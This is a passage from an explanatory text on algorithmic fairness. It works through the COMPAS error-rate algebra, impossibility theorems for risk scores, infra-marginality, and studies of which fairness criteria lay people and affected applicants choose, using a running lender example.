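Chouldechova explained the COMPAS figures with a short piece of algebra. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $TPR$ and $FPR$ its true and false positive rates, and $PPV$ (positive predictive value) the share of positive predictions that are right. The true positives make up $p\times TPR$ of the group and the false positives $(1-p)\times FPR$. By the definition of $PPV$, there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false positives for every true positive, so

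$$\frac{(1-p)\,FPR}{p\,TPR}=\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

and therefore

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times TPR$$

In Broward County, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The formula gives $1.06\times0.59\times0.72=0.45$ for black defendants and $0.65\times0.69\times0.52=0.23$ for white defendants, the false positive rates that ProPublica reported.

The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition. If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $TPR$, the last two factors are the same for both groups. Their false positive rates must therefore differ whenever their base rates do, unless the system produces no false positives or no true positives.

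The lender from the earlier sections approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, but 80% of its approved applicants repay in A and only 63% in B. Suppose it wants to raise B's figure to 80% and still approve 80% of B's repayers. The identity gives

$$FPR_B=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times0.8\approx8.6\%$$

The lender still approves 24 repayers in group B, but it can now approve only 6 of the 70 defaulters instead of 14. Predictive parity holds, but equalized odds fails because defaulters have a 20% chance of getting a loan in group A and an 8.6% chance in group B.

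Few people would object to that result. Creditworthy applicants have the same chance of a loan in both groups, so equal opportunity still holds, and the only people worse off are eight who would have defaulted. The same arithmetic is much harder to accept in a courtroom, where false positives are people who may lose their liberty for crimes they were not going to commit.

Chouldechova's options are to give up one of three criteria (equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or equal predictive values) and keep the other two. In Broward County, equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive values equal would mean giving a low rating to about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ.

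According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, she tried this on the Broward data by reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The share of higher-risk ratings that proved right stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. A judge would have had to accept that the same rating now meant a greater risk for a black defendant than for a white one.

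### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg told ProPublica that he had at first hoped to repair COMPAS, by reducing its false findings while keeping its predictive value. Instead, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no repair was available. Their theorem covers scores as well as yes-or-no predictions, and it concerns three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group
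- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who do not have it

A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

The lender's figures show why. If its scores are calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to the number of people in the group who would repay. (Ten people with a score of 0.8 contribute 8 to the total, and 8 of them repay.) Let $x$ be the average score of people who would default and $y$ the average score of people who would repay. The balance conditions require the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups, so

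$$50x+50y=50\ \text{ in group A},\qquad 70x+30y=30\ \text{ in group B}$$

The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, so every defaulter must get a score of 0 and every repayer a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. For example, giving everybody the base rate as their score would satisfy all three conditions, but it would be useless to a lender.

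The proof holds even if the system knows the exact probability of repayment for every kind of file, so more computing power doesn't help. It also applies to human decision-makers. Demographic parity in scores, which requires equal average scores across groups, is also incompatible with calibration when base rates differ, because calibrated scores average out to the base rate in each group. Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude that, outside the special cases, people can always find natural grounds to criticise a set of risk scores as biased. They do not recommend one condition over another.

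### One threshold, unequal error rates

An institution could ignore these rates, estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, and apply one threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend this rule as a good starting point and argue that it fits legal and economic ideas of discrimination better than equal error rates do. The rule usually produces unequal error rates, even when every estimate is correct.

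Suppose the lender can sort applicants into two kinds, those with an 80% chance of repaying and those with a 20% chance. These figures are exactly right in both groups, and the lender approves anyone whose chance is above 50%. (To keep the numbers whole, 32 people in B would repay here instead of 30.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance, approved | 50 | 20 |
| 20% chance, refused | 50 | 80 |
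| Would repay | 50 | 32 |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

Group membership did not affect the decisions, but creditworthy people in group B got loans much less often because half of them had files that made them look like bad risks.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In their sense, discrimination happens at the margin, as when a lender demands more of one group's borderline applicants than of another's. Error rates also average over people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if prosecutors started charging black people with minor drug offences and judges released all of them as low risk, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall, even though the policy arguably harmed black people. The rate would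 fall because it would cover more people who were never likely to be detained.

Predictive values have the same weakness. A traditional test for discrimination compares how often different groups repay their loans. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender seems to have held them to a higher standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain that repayment rates can differ even when the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. They analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that such tests can mislead in practice. The objection therefore weakens Northpointe's defence as well as ProPublica's accusation.

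Enforcing equal error rates means giving up a single risk threshold for everyone. Using the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that judges should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of a violent offence. The best way to equalise false positive rates under that assumption is to use two thresholds, 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, as its own discussion shows.) Judges would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this harms both groups, since black communities would suffer most of the crimes committed by the additional people released.

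Their argument is strong if the risk estimates are accurate and a mistake does equal harm whoever it affects. They concede that either assumption can fail. For instance, detaining a black defendant might do more social damage than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds. A single threshold also conflicts with individual fairness, because applicants with a 49% and a 51% chance of repaying get opposite answers. Friedler and colleagues prove that any non-random rule that chooses from a fixed list of answers must treat some very similar people differently, unless it gives everyone the same answer.

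### Near misses and better predictions

Fairness constraints in practice allow some tolerance, so exact equality may be unnecessary. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even a system that only approximately meets their three conditions must have approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect predictions. But the theorem doesn't specify how nearly equal the base rates, or how nearly perfect the predictions, must be for a tolerance of, say, five percentage points. Chouldechova calculated which error rates would be possible for black defendants in Broward County if the predictive values could differ slightly between groups, and found quite a large range even when the difference was at most five points.

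The lender could also come close to meeting both criteria. If it learned to recognise and reject 4 of the 14 defaulters it now approves in B, 71% of its approved applicants there would repay. The gap in predictive value would shrink from 17 points to 9, and the false positive rates, now equal, would differ by 6 points. A regulator that tolerated gaps of up to ten points would pass the lender on both.

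The theorems show that two measures can't both be equal across groups, but both can still be improved. Suppose better data allow the lender to approve 90% of repayers and only 10% of defaulters in each group. Equalized odds still holds. The share of approved applicants who repay rises from 80% to 90% in A and from 63% to 79% in B, so the gap between the groups falls to 11 points. Creditworthy applicants in both groups are better off, and so is the lender. The impossibility theorems are therefore not a good reason to leave a poor model alone.

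Some combinations of criteria that sound impossible can also be achieved. The original lender could have had both calibrated scores and approvals that satisfy equalized odds. It would give approved files a score of 0.8 in A and 0.63 in B, and refused files 0.2 in A and 0.10 in B. Apart from rounding, each score matches the repayment rate of the files that receive it, and a threshold of 0.5 produces the same approvals as before. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, because repayers in B have a lower average score than repayers in A. Predictive parity still fails. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, credit Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with working out in 2021 the conditions under which such scores exist. Whether this would satisfy a stakeholder depends on whether they care about the score or the decision.

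### Are the base rates real?

The conflict arises only if base rates differ, and nobody observes base rates directly. Police records show arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the gap between the recorded base rates will be larger or smaller than the true gap, and the measured error rates will be wrong too.

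Friedler and colleagues base the choice between criteria on what we assume about the data and the groups. If the data can be trusted, treating people with similar records alike guarantees that truly similar people receive similar decisions. If "we're all equal" is true, giving the groups similar decisions guarantees non-discrimination as they define it. If the groups really differ, giving them similar decisions causes harm, because members of the group that performs better receive worse decisions than less able people in the other. On this view, two parties who demand different criteria may disagree only about the facts. If the groups really are equal, the exception for equal base rates applies and the criteria can all hold for true outcomes, but they will still conflict in the recorded data.

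This reply probably cannot explain the whole difference in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests for minor drug offences may reflect policing more than behaviour, but note that researchers consider arrests for violence less prone to this error. The gap remained for violent offences, for which 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again. They regard the difference as real and attribute it to past social and economic discrimination.

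Friedler and his co-authors allow for that possibility. One can also read "we're all equal" as a moral choice to treat groups as equal because their members did not choose the circumstances that made them differ. Better crime statistics could not refute this version. Someone who holds it would favour equal decisions over equal error rates and has no reason to want a calibrated score.

### Changing what the decision does

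In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argues that the dilemma looks inescapable only because researchers analyse one decision and treat everything around it as fixed. He wants institutions to reduce both the inequalities that lead to different base rates and the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision.

A formula of Chouldechova's shows how much the second of these reforms could achieve. Suppose a higher-risk rating brings the maximum penalty $t_{\max}$ and a low rating the minimum $t_{\min}$. Among people who do not reoffend, black defendants then receive a longer average penalty than white defendants by

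$$(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\times(FPR_{\text{black}}-FPR_{\text{white}})$$

With the Broward error rates, the difference is about two and a half months if the harsher penalty is a year and the lighter one is nothing. If the harsher penalty is a month instead, the difference is about six days. The false positive rates are just as unequal in both cases, but their effect is much smaller in the second.

A high rating can even bring a benefit. The federal courts' Post Conviction Risk Assessment is meant to guide efforts to reduce a person's risk, so a high score may lead to more support. If Broward County used COMPAS this way, the main complaint would come from reoffenders who got a low rating and no help, and white reoffenders got low ratings more often. Broward officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores. Green's approach is persuasive for courts, which can choose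 what to do with a risky defendant. It is harder to apply to a lender with limited money, and a developer usually has no power to apply it.

### When people respond to the system

Base rates can also change because people react to the system that judges them. Penn and Patty model people who decide whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying their taxes, knowing how the institution will classify them. Compliance has a cost $c$, which varies from person to person, and a favourable decision is worth $r$. A person complies if

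$$c\le r\,(TPR-FPR)$$

With true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 60 percentage points. If that decision is worth $1,000, people will comply as long as it costs them no more than $600. A larger reward therefore leads more people to comply, which raises the base rate.

This lets the institution avoid the impossibility. It first equalises the error rates, with some randomisation if necessary, and then adjusts the reward in each group until the base rates match. Equal error rates and equal base rates together produce equal predictive values. Penn and Patty prove that, under mild conditions, suitable rewards always exist. However, the same decision may now be worth more to one group than to the other. In one of their examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive. The institution raises the second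 group to 50% by rewarding a favourable decision there, and attaches no reward to it in the first.

Sometimes equal rewards are enough. In another example, a large enough reward for everybody raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the only equal "reward" that works is a penalty for complying, which lowers compliance from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both, a result Penn and Patty call levelling down. If complying is harder throughout one group than throughout the other, no equal reward can work, and the institution has to choose between equal statistics and equal consequences.

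The result is an existence proof and uses no data from any real institution. To set the rewards, the institution would need to know the distribution of compliance costs in each group. The model also requires people to be able to change the behaviour in question when they learn the rules, so Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal history. Loan repayment fits only partly, because a borrower who budgets carefully may still be unable to repay if she loses her job.

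## Which fairness criteria do people choose when offered a list?

The impossibility theorems force institutions to choose between criteria, and several research teams have asked members of the public which they would pick. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, argue that because predictions affect people's lives, the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given setting. If they are right, a good survey could determine which criterion to use.

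So far the surveys disagree. They are part of a larger literature on how people judge algorithmic decisions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) covers 39 empirical studies from that literature, with over 25,000 observations. Researchers ran 23 of them in the United States alone. The 39 studies define and measure fairness so differently that combining their results would mean little, so it is more useful to look at what each experiment showed participants.

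### Inferring a criterion from twenty choices

Srivastava and colleagues did not ask participants to name a criterion. They showed each participant ten imaginary people, marked by race and sex, along with what each person went on to do and what two algorithms had predicted. The participant picked the algorithm that seemed "more discriminatory", explained why, and went on to another pair, up to 20 times. From these choices the researchers inferred which of four criteria the participant was following: demographic parity, equal error rates, equal false negative rates or equal false discovery rates. (The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that turn out wrong, so equalising it amounts to predictive parity.)

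In a simplified test with two groups, three of the five people in group A will reoffend, and one of the five in group B will.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend in A | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Predicted to reoffend in B | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Wrong predictions in A | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong predictions in B | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Each algorithm makes two mistakes. Someone who cares about demographic parity should object to Algorithm 1, because it predicts reoffending only in group A, while Algorithm 2 should bother someone who cares about equal error rates, because both of its mistakes are about group B.

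People sometimes answer carelessly, so the method treats an answer as a clue and not as proof. For each criterion $h$, it gives the two algorithms inequality scores $I_1$ and $I_2$, and assumes that a follower of $h$ picks Algorithm 1 as the more discriminatory with probability

$$P(1\mid h)=\frac{e^{I_1}}{e^{I_1}+e^{I_2}}$$

The score is 0 when the groups have equal figures. With two groups, it is 0.5 when one group has all the positive predictions or all the errors. In this test, a follower of demographic parity would pick Algorithm 1 62% of the time and a follower of equal error rates 38% of the time. Bayes' rule then revises the probability of each criterion:

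$$P(h\mid \text{answer})\propto P(\text{answer}\mid h)\,P(h)$$

If these were the only two candidates and equally likely at the start, one answer against Algorithm 1 would raise the probability of demographic parity to 62%, and three in a row would raise it to 82%.

The researchers had 9,262 possible tests. In their simulations, they needed at least 600 randomly chosen tests before one criterion clearly stood out, but only about 20 when they chose each new test to best separate the remaining criteria.

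The researchers recruited 100 workers per scenario on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Demographic parity fitted the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in a skin cancer scenario, with a likelihood above 80% for each of these participants. No other criterion fitted more than 4%, and the remaining participants did not clearly follow any of the four criteria. Predictive parity, which Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS, fitted two people in the crime scenario and nobody in the skin cancer scenario. The researchers had expected equal false positive or false negative rates to fit the most participants in the crime scenario, and equal accuracy to do so in the medical one.

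The design may have favoured demographic parity, because participants could spot a violation from the predictions alone, whereas every other criterion required comparing each prediction with the actual outcome. A typical explanation from someone matched with demographic parity was "It expected only black females to reoffend", which doesn't mention whether the prediction was right. Srivastava and colleagues checked for this with a second interface that calculated the gaps under all four criteria. Demographic parity then fitted 17 of 20 participants for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer, which is short of the majority they report for both. The result for crime looks fairly solid, but some of the support for demographic parity in the cancer case may have come from people who found the other criteria too much work to calculate.

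The researchers also made both algorithms in each test equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy for equality. No participant could be affected by the algorithm they chose.

### Other lists, other favourites

For *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to compare two models for granting bail. Each model equalised one property between black and white defendants and left another unequal. In one comparison, one model was correct for 61% of defendants in each group but mistakenly denied bail to 45% of one group and 24% of the other. The other model mistakenly denied bail to 35% of each group but was correct for 79% of one group and 53% of the other. Other comparisons involved the rate at which each group got bail and whether the model used race as an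 input.

Participants leaned towards equal false positive rates over equal accuracy, but on every trade-off, sizeable shares of participants strongly preferred each side. Participants also tended to call a model biased if it granted bail to black and white defendants at equal rates but mistakenly denied it to black defendants more often. Such a model satisfies demographic parity, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the 80% that Srivastava and colleagues reported. The only model that an overwhelming majority considered fair granted bail to more black defendants than white ones and did not use race.

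*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) drew its list from definitions that compare individuals. Participants imagined a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants, and rated three ways of doing so on a scale from 1 to 9. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

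In a first sample of 200, participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for all four pairs of repayment rates tested. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant when the rates were 55% and 50%, or 70% and 40%. A second sample of 1,800 also learned the applicants' race. The proportional split again did best overall. When the repayment rates were far apart, participants thought it fairer to give everything to the stronger applicant than to split equally, but only if the stronger applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues take this as some support for affirmative action. All three definitions they tested treat race as irrelevant once the repayment rates are known, so none can express this view.

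They call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", but it is different from calibration within groups. The rule is also of limited use to a lender that must approve or refuse each application in full, because the lender could follow it only by holding a lottery.

### What people knew about the gap

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) varied what participants knew about the cause of a gap. In one of its 28 questions, a hospital has two cancer models, one trained only on patients of Race A and 88% accurate, the other trained only on patients of Race B and 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems: one 88% accurate for both races, one 83% accurate for both, and one 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

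When the separate models performed equally well, or the question omitted them, participants preferred a system with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead was statistically significant over the 83% system but weaker over the 88% system.

It is strange that anyone would prefer 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B to 88% for both, since the second option is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Some participants may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for Race B, or thought that any system that achieved it must have been manipulated.

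Participants' choices also depended on how much training data each group had. If the group with better results also had three or twenty times as much data, participants showed no significant preference among the three systems. If it had better results despite having less data, they mostly favoured keeping the difference. They seem to have accepted a gap more readily when they thought the task was harder for one group, and less readily when they could blame the data collection. This resembles the argument about infra-marginality, in which unequal error rates can arise without unequal treatment. It may also explain why demographic parity received support in the earlier experiment, where participants saw gaps between groups but weren't told what had caused them.

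Tong and colleagues surveyed an unusual sample, recruited through a university computer science department, student dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who began the survey, they kept 85 who finished it, took their time and answered repeated questions consistently. Of these, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale.

### Prices and wording

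People's answers also depend on what equality costs. Srivastava and colleagues ran a separate survey in which participants chose between three algorithms:

| | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Compromise | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

More people favoured overall accuracy for skin cancer than for flu, and for jail time than for bail. The researchers conclude that accuracy matters more than equality when the stakes are high. But the equal algorithm is less accurate than the most accurate one for both women and men. A participant could reject it as levelling down without ranking accuracy above equality in general.

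*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) examined trade-offs among more values. Its 777 American participants each considered one of four uses of automated decisions and chose between options that protected one value but compromised another. In the table below, privacy means that an employee cannot find out whether a particular person's sensitive record was in the training data, and security means that nobody can tamper with the system.

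| Share who put this value ahead of fairness | Prison sentences | Hiring | Mortgages | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 68% | 75% | 78% |
| Privacy | 37% | 24% | 60% | 54% |
| Security | 60% | 49% | 67% | 55% |

Participants also preferred accuracy to security in all four settings, choosing it between 60% and 74% of the time. Preferences between privacy and fairness varied most across settings, but the sensitive record varied as well. It concerned wealth in the prison scenario, a criminal past in hiring, minority status in mortgages and mental illness in insurance. Some participants thought employers should know about criminal records. We therefore can't tell whether participants valued fairness more in hiring or cared less about keeping criminal records private.

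The wording makes the top row a poor guide to real constraints, even though it seems to show that most people would give up fairness for accuracy. Bosri and colleagues described bias as a system that "favors brunettes", a group with no history of privilege or exclusion. They chose "favors" so that participants would not feel pressed to give the socially acceptable answer, and they acknowledge that another wording might have produced other results. One participant reasoned that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group", but when jobs are scarce, favouring brunettes means turning away somebody else.

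Participants also had to accept "highly incorrect" results to get a system with no bias. The lender discussed earlier brought its gap in approval rates within tolerance by raising its error rate from 20% to 20.6%, and somebody who refused the trade-off offered to participants might well accept the lender's. Many participants did not see accuracy and fairness as opposed. They said that a wrong result is itself unfair to the person who receives it.

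This is also relevant to the disagreement between the two criminal justice studies. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while Harrison and colleagues asked about bias and fairness separately and got different answers to the two questions. Some of their participants considered a model unbiased but still unfair, in some cases because it mistakenly denied bail to large numbers of both black and white defendants. Neither a question about discrimination nor a criterion that only compares groups can capture that complaint.

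*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judged identical assessments less fair when they believed an algorithm had made them. In most of the trade-offs that Harrison and colleagues tested, participants preferred a human judge to either model, so asking people to choose only between two models conceals how many want neither.

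Differences between the samples probably explain less, though few of the studies could test this. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, race, age, education or politics. In the crime scenario, demographic parity fitted the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. But only 19% of participants were conservative, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

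### Do people understand the options?

A preference between criteria means little if people misunderstand them. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* by presenting criteria as rules that a hiring manager had to follow, without mentioning algorithms. Participants then answered nine questions about what the rule implied, including whether it always let the manager send offers only to the most qualified applicants.

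In a first study, 147 people learned about demographic parity and got 6.2 of the nine questions right on average. However, 57 said they had relied wholly or partly on their own ideas of fairness when answering. They generally seem to have done so because they did not understand the rule, not because they disliked it.

A second study assigned each of 349 people to one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. The average score on questions about the assigned rule was 53%, not far above guessing, since most questions had only two possible answers. People assigned equal false negative rates scored lowest, 11 percentage points below those assigned demographic parity. Several could not see why a manager would turn down qualified candidates. Yet this rule is equivalent to equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it, and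 common fairness software supports it. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school.

These scores are rough, because Saha and colleagues had to discard questions that did not fit well with the rest, leaving only four on equal false negative rates. But the ranking is another reason to interpret the popularity of demographic parity cautiously, since people may choose it partly because it is easy to understand.

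People who understood a rule better also tended to like it less. In the first study, those who disagreed with demographic parity had answered 7.0 questions correctly, and those who agreed with it 5.5. The second study found the same tendency, but very weakly (a correlation of about 0.11). Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may notice its trade-offs or, more worryingly, that people who don't understand it may fail to object when it harms them. Either way, an institution should not treat a lack of complaints as consent.

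### When the decision is about you

Participants in most of these experiments judged decisions about strangers, but those in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) judged a decision about themselves. The researchers told Mechanical Turk workers that an experimental algorithm would decide whether they received a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates, which were either about 6% for every group or very unequal, for example 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The workers then learned whether they had passed, which the researchers had decided at random, and rated the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale.

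Among the 579 workers in the analysis, failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points, and seeing unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points. Failing lowered ratings whether workers had expected to pass or fail, and the effect was smallest among people with more than a bachelor's degree. Publishing details of how the algorithm worked did not raise ratings overall, but it made people react more strongly to unequal error rates.

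Wang and colleagues warn that evaluations based on users' feedback must allow for this effect. A bank that surveyed its applicants could improve its fairness rating by approving more of them, without making the groups any more equal. The workers still cared about unequal error rates after learning their own result, but this concern may not affect what people do. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports experiments in which people could improve their qualifications between decisions. The model's fairness towards groups had no reliable effect on whether they tried to improve or kept dealing with the model.

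*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposes a direct test of whether people choose the same fairness criteria when the result affects them. The experiment would have 1,000 online workers transcribe handwriting and then vote on how to distribute a bonus. Half would vote hypothetically, while the others would know that one of their votes would take effect. The pay rules they could choose correspond to fairness criteria, with the same pay for each group resembling demographic parity and equal pay for equal work resembling equal opportunity. Comparing the two sets of votes would give an estimate of how well survey answers predict real choices. The paper contains no results, so it remains unclear how closely the hypothetical choices in the other studies match those people would make if the consequences were real.

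### What a majority can justify

If a better survey avoided all these problems and most people still chose the same criterion, institutions would have good reasons to take that preference into account. *Fair governance with humans and machines* points out that democratic government has to respond in some way to citizens' preferences about procedures, and that people's sense of fair procedure affects whether they see government as legitimate and comply with the law. A court that adopts a criterion most people reject may lose their cooperation, even if the criterion is a good one. When two criteria are both morally acceptable, it is sensible to choose the more popular one.

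A criterion's popularity doesn't make it right. Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive ethics, meaning the study of what people believe, but their view that the most appropriate criterion is the one people hold is a moral claim that needs its own defence. In their cancer scenario, demographic parity would rule out perfect prediction if base rates differed. For example, if 10% of one group and 2% of another had skin cancer, diagnosing 6% of each would mean missing cancers in the first group and wrongly diagnosing healthy people in the second. It is unlikely that 73% of the participants wanted this. They were asked which of two equally accurate algorithms looked more discriminatory, not whether a hospital should give up accuracy to equalise diagnoses.

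Saxena and colleagues more modestly regard public attitudes as a useful input to a conversation between technologists and ethicists, and note that people's moral judgements are often inconsistent and unreasoned. They suggest studying whether people judge differently after reasoning impartially about a case. Such considered judgements would be a better basis for policy than quick ratings from participants paid 20 cents.

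A majority's choice has the least authority when it harms a minority. Fairness constraints exist partly to protect groups that others might neglect, and the experiment with the Masters qualification suggests that people think better of a system when it favours them. If most applicants belong to the group that a lender's model treats well, a vote among applicants could simply endorse the model. That vote would not weaken the objection of a creditworthy applicant whom the lender had wrongly refused.

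There may be no criterion that beats each of the others in a majority vote. For example, a third of people might rank demographic parity first, equalized odds second and predictive parity third. Another third might rank equalized odds first, predictive parity second and demographic parity third, and the rest might rank predictive parity first, demographic parity second and equalized odds third. Two thirds would then prefer demographic parity to equalized odds, two thirds equalized odds to predictive parity, and two thirds predictive parity to demographic parity. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that designers need a method for combining preferences as well as a way to measure them. Without an agreed method, whoever sets the order of the pairwise votes can determine which criterion wins.

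## What do affected people ask for in their own terms?

In the experiments in the previous section, participants could choose only between options researchers had prepared. A loan applicant who resented questions about her phone, or wanted to talk to somebody before the bank refused her, could not have said so. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a dissertation on recommender systems, Smith (2025) observes that researchers rarely involve the people a system affects when deciding what fairness should mean for it.

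A few teams have asked people more open-ended questions. Existing fairness constraints can express some of the concerns they heard, and could express others if someone collected new data or agreed on a new measure. The rest, including the concern that there should be no model at all, can't be expressed as a condition on a model's decisions.

### Applicants as auditors

*I think this is fair* gave 30 people without AI expertise the job that a fairness auditor normally does. Each participant saw a simple credit model that used 20 features from a German dataset to sort applicants into good and bad credit risks. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose the features on which they wanted the model to be fair, picked a measure for each, and set a tolerance. They could choose from eight standard measures or describe their own.

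The 26 participants in the main analysis chose six features each on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 choices each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependents and 10 chose the purpose of the loan, none of which discrimination law protects. They often said that such a feature had nothing to do with repayment, or that a bank should not prejudge people's choices. A constraint can easily accommodate this, because a developer can equalise true positive rates between people with and without a telephone in the same way as between women and men.

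Twenty participants also chose different measures for different features, whereas developers often apply one measure throughout. Of the 128 pairings of a feature with a measure, 31 used counterfactual fairness. In the version participants saw, this measure holds when changing only one feature in an applicant's file leaves the decision the same. Another 20 pairings used equal opportunity, and 10 used equalized odds. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it had fitted the choices of most participants in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. Those participants were looking for signs of discrimination in predictions about ten strangers. The applicants in this study read an explanation of each measure's strengths and limitations, which may have discouraged them from choosing demographic parity.

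Counterfactual fairness was popular with participants, but it may not give them the outcomes they expect. If a model does not use the gender column, changing that column can never change its decision, so a lender could pass this test by deleting the column. Several participants wanted this, because they chose the measure to remove the influence of irrelevant features. But Kamiran and Calders found that deleting a column can leave the gap between groups almost unchanged. A participant who chose this measure for gender could still be dismayed by how few women a passing model approved.

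Participants described their own measure in 28 of the pairings, mostly by combining existing measures. Some wanted both counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity, which would rule out a direct effect of gender and protect creditworthy women as a group.

Participants' tolerances were mostly stricter than those in expert practice, which often allows a gap of 10%, or of 20% under the American rule of thumb. For the most common pairings, average tolerances ran from 3.2% (equalized odds for foreign workers) to 6% (counterfactual fairness for age), and the researchers describe participants' preferences as mostly below 6%. Tolerances for participants' own measures varied much more, from 0.5% to 40%.

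These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Approval rates of 50% and 40% just satisfy the American rule, which compares their ratio, but they differ by ten points. For counterfactual fairness, 6% means that the decision would change for six applicants in a hundred. The researchers also asked how much unfairness people would accept without saying that a lower figure could mean more mistakes or fewer loans. Strict tolerances also need a lot of data. By the bound used earlier for approval rates, a lender that measured no gap would still need about 4,000 applicants from each group to establish that the true gap was within three points. The answers are good evidence that people expect more than current practice offers, but weak evidence for any particular number.

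The researchers excluded four of their 30 recruits because those four judged the model by its inputs. They wanted it to use the information that shows whether someone can afford a loan, and did not ask how its decisions affected different groups. Excluding them made sense in a study of outcomes, but it removed a view of fairness they had volunteered.

### From a complaint to a formula

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, a follow-up by much the same team, 18 people first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then learned about the standard measures and turned their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. When the software did not support an idea, the researchers wrote code for it on the spot.

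The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a standard measure unchanged, eight combined several, and six were new measures of outcomes. The other 18 were about how the model used information.

| What the participant wanted | The criterion |
|---|---|
| Unskilled workers with good credit should not lose out | Equal opportunity between unskilled workers and everyone else |
| Gender should make no difference | Switching an applicant's gender never changes the prediction, and men and women are rated "good credit" equally often |
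| The model should not turn away good borrowers | A limit on the share of good borrowers whom it rejects |
| Irrelevant personal details should stay out | No use of gender, foreign-worker status or telephone in training |
| Financial history should decide | Zero weight on gender and age, some weight on savings, and the largest weight on credit history |

One participant wanted the model to give foreign workers the same benefit of the doubt as other people on short loans. With $F=1$ for a foreign worker, the criterion was

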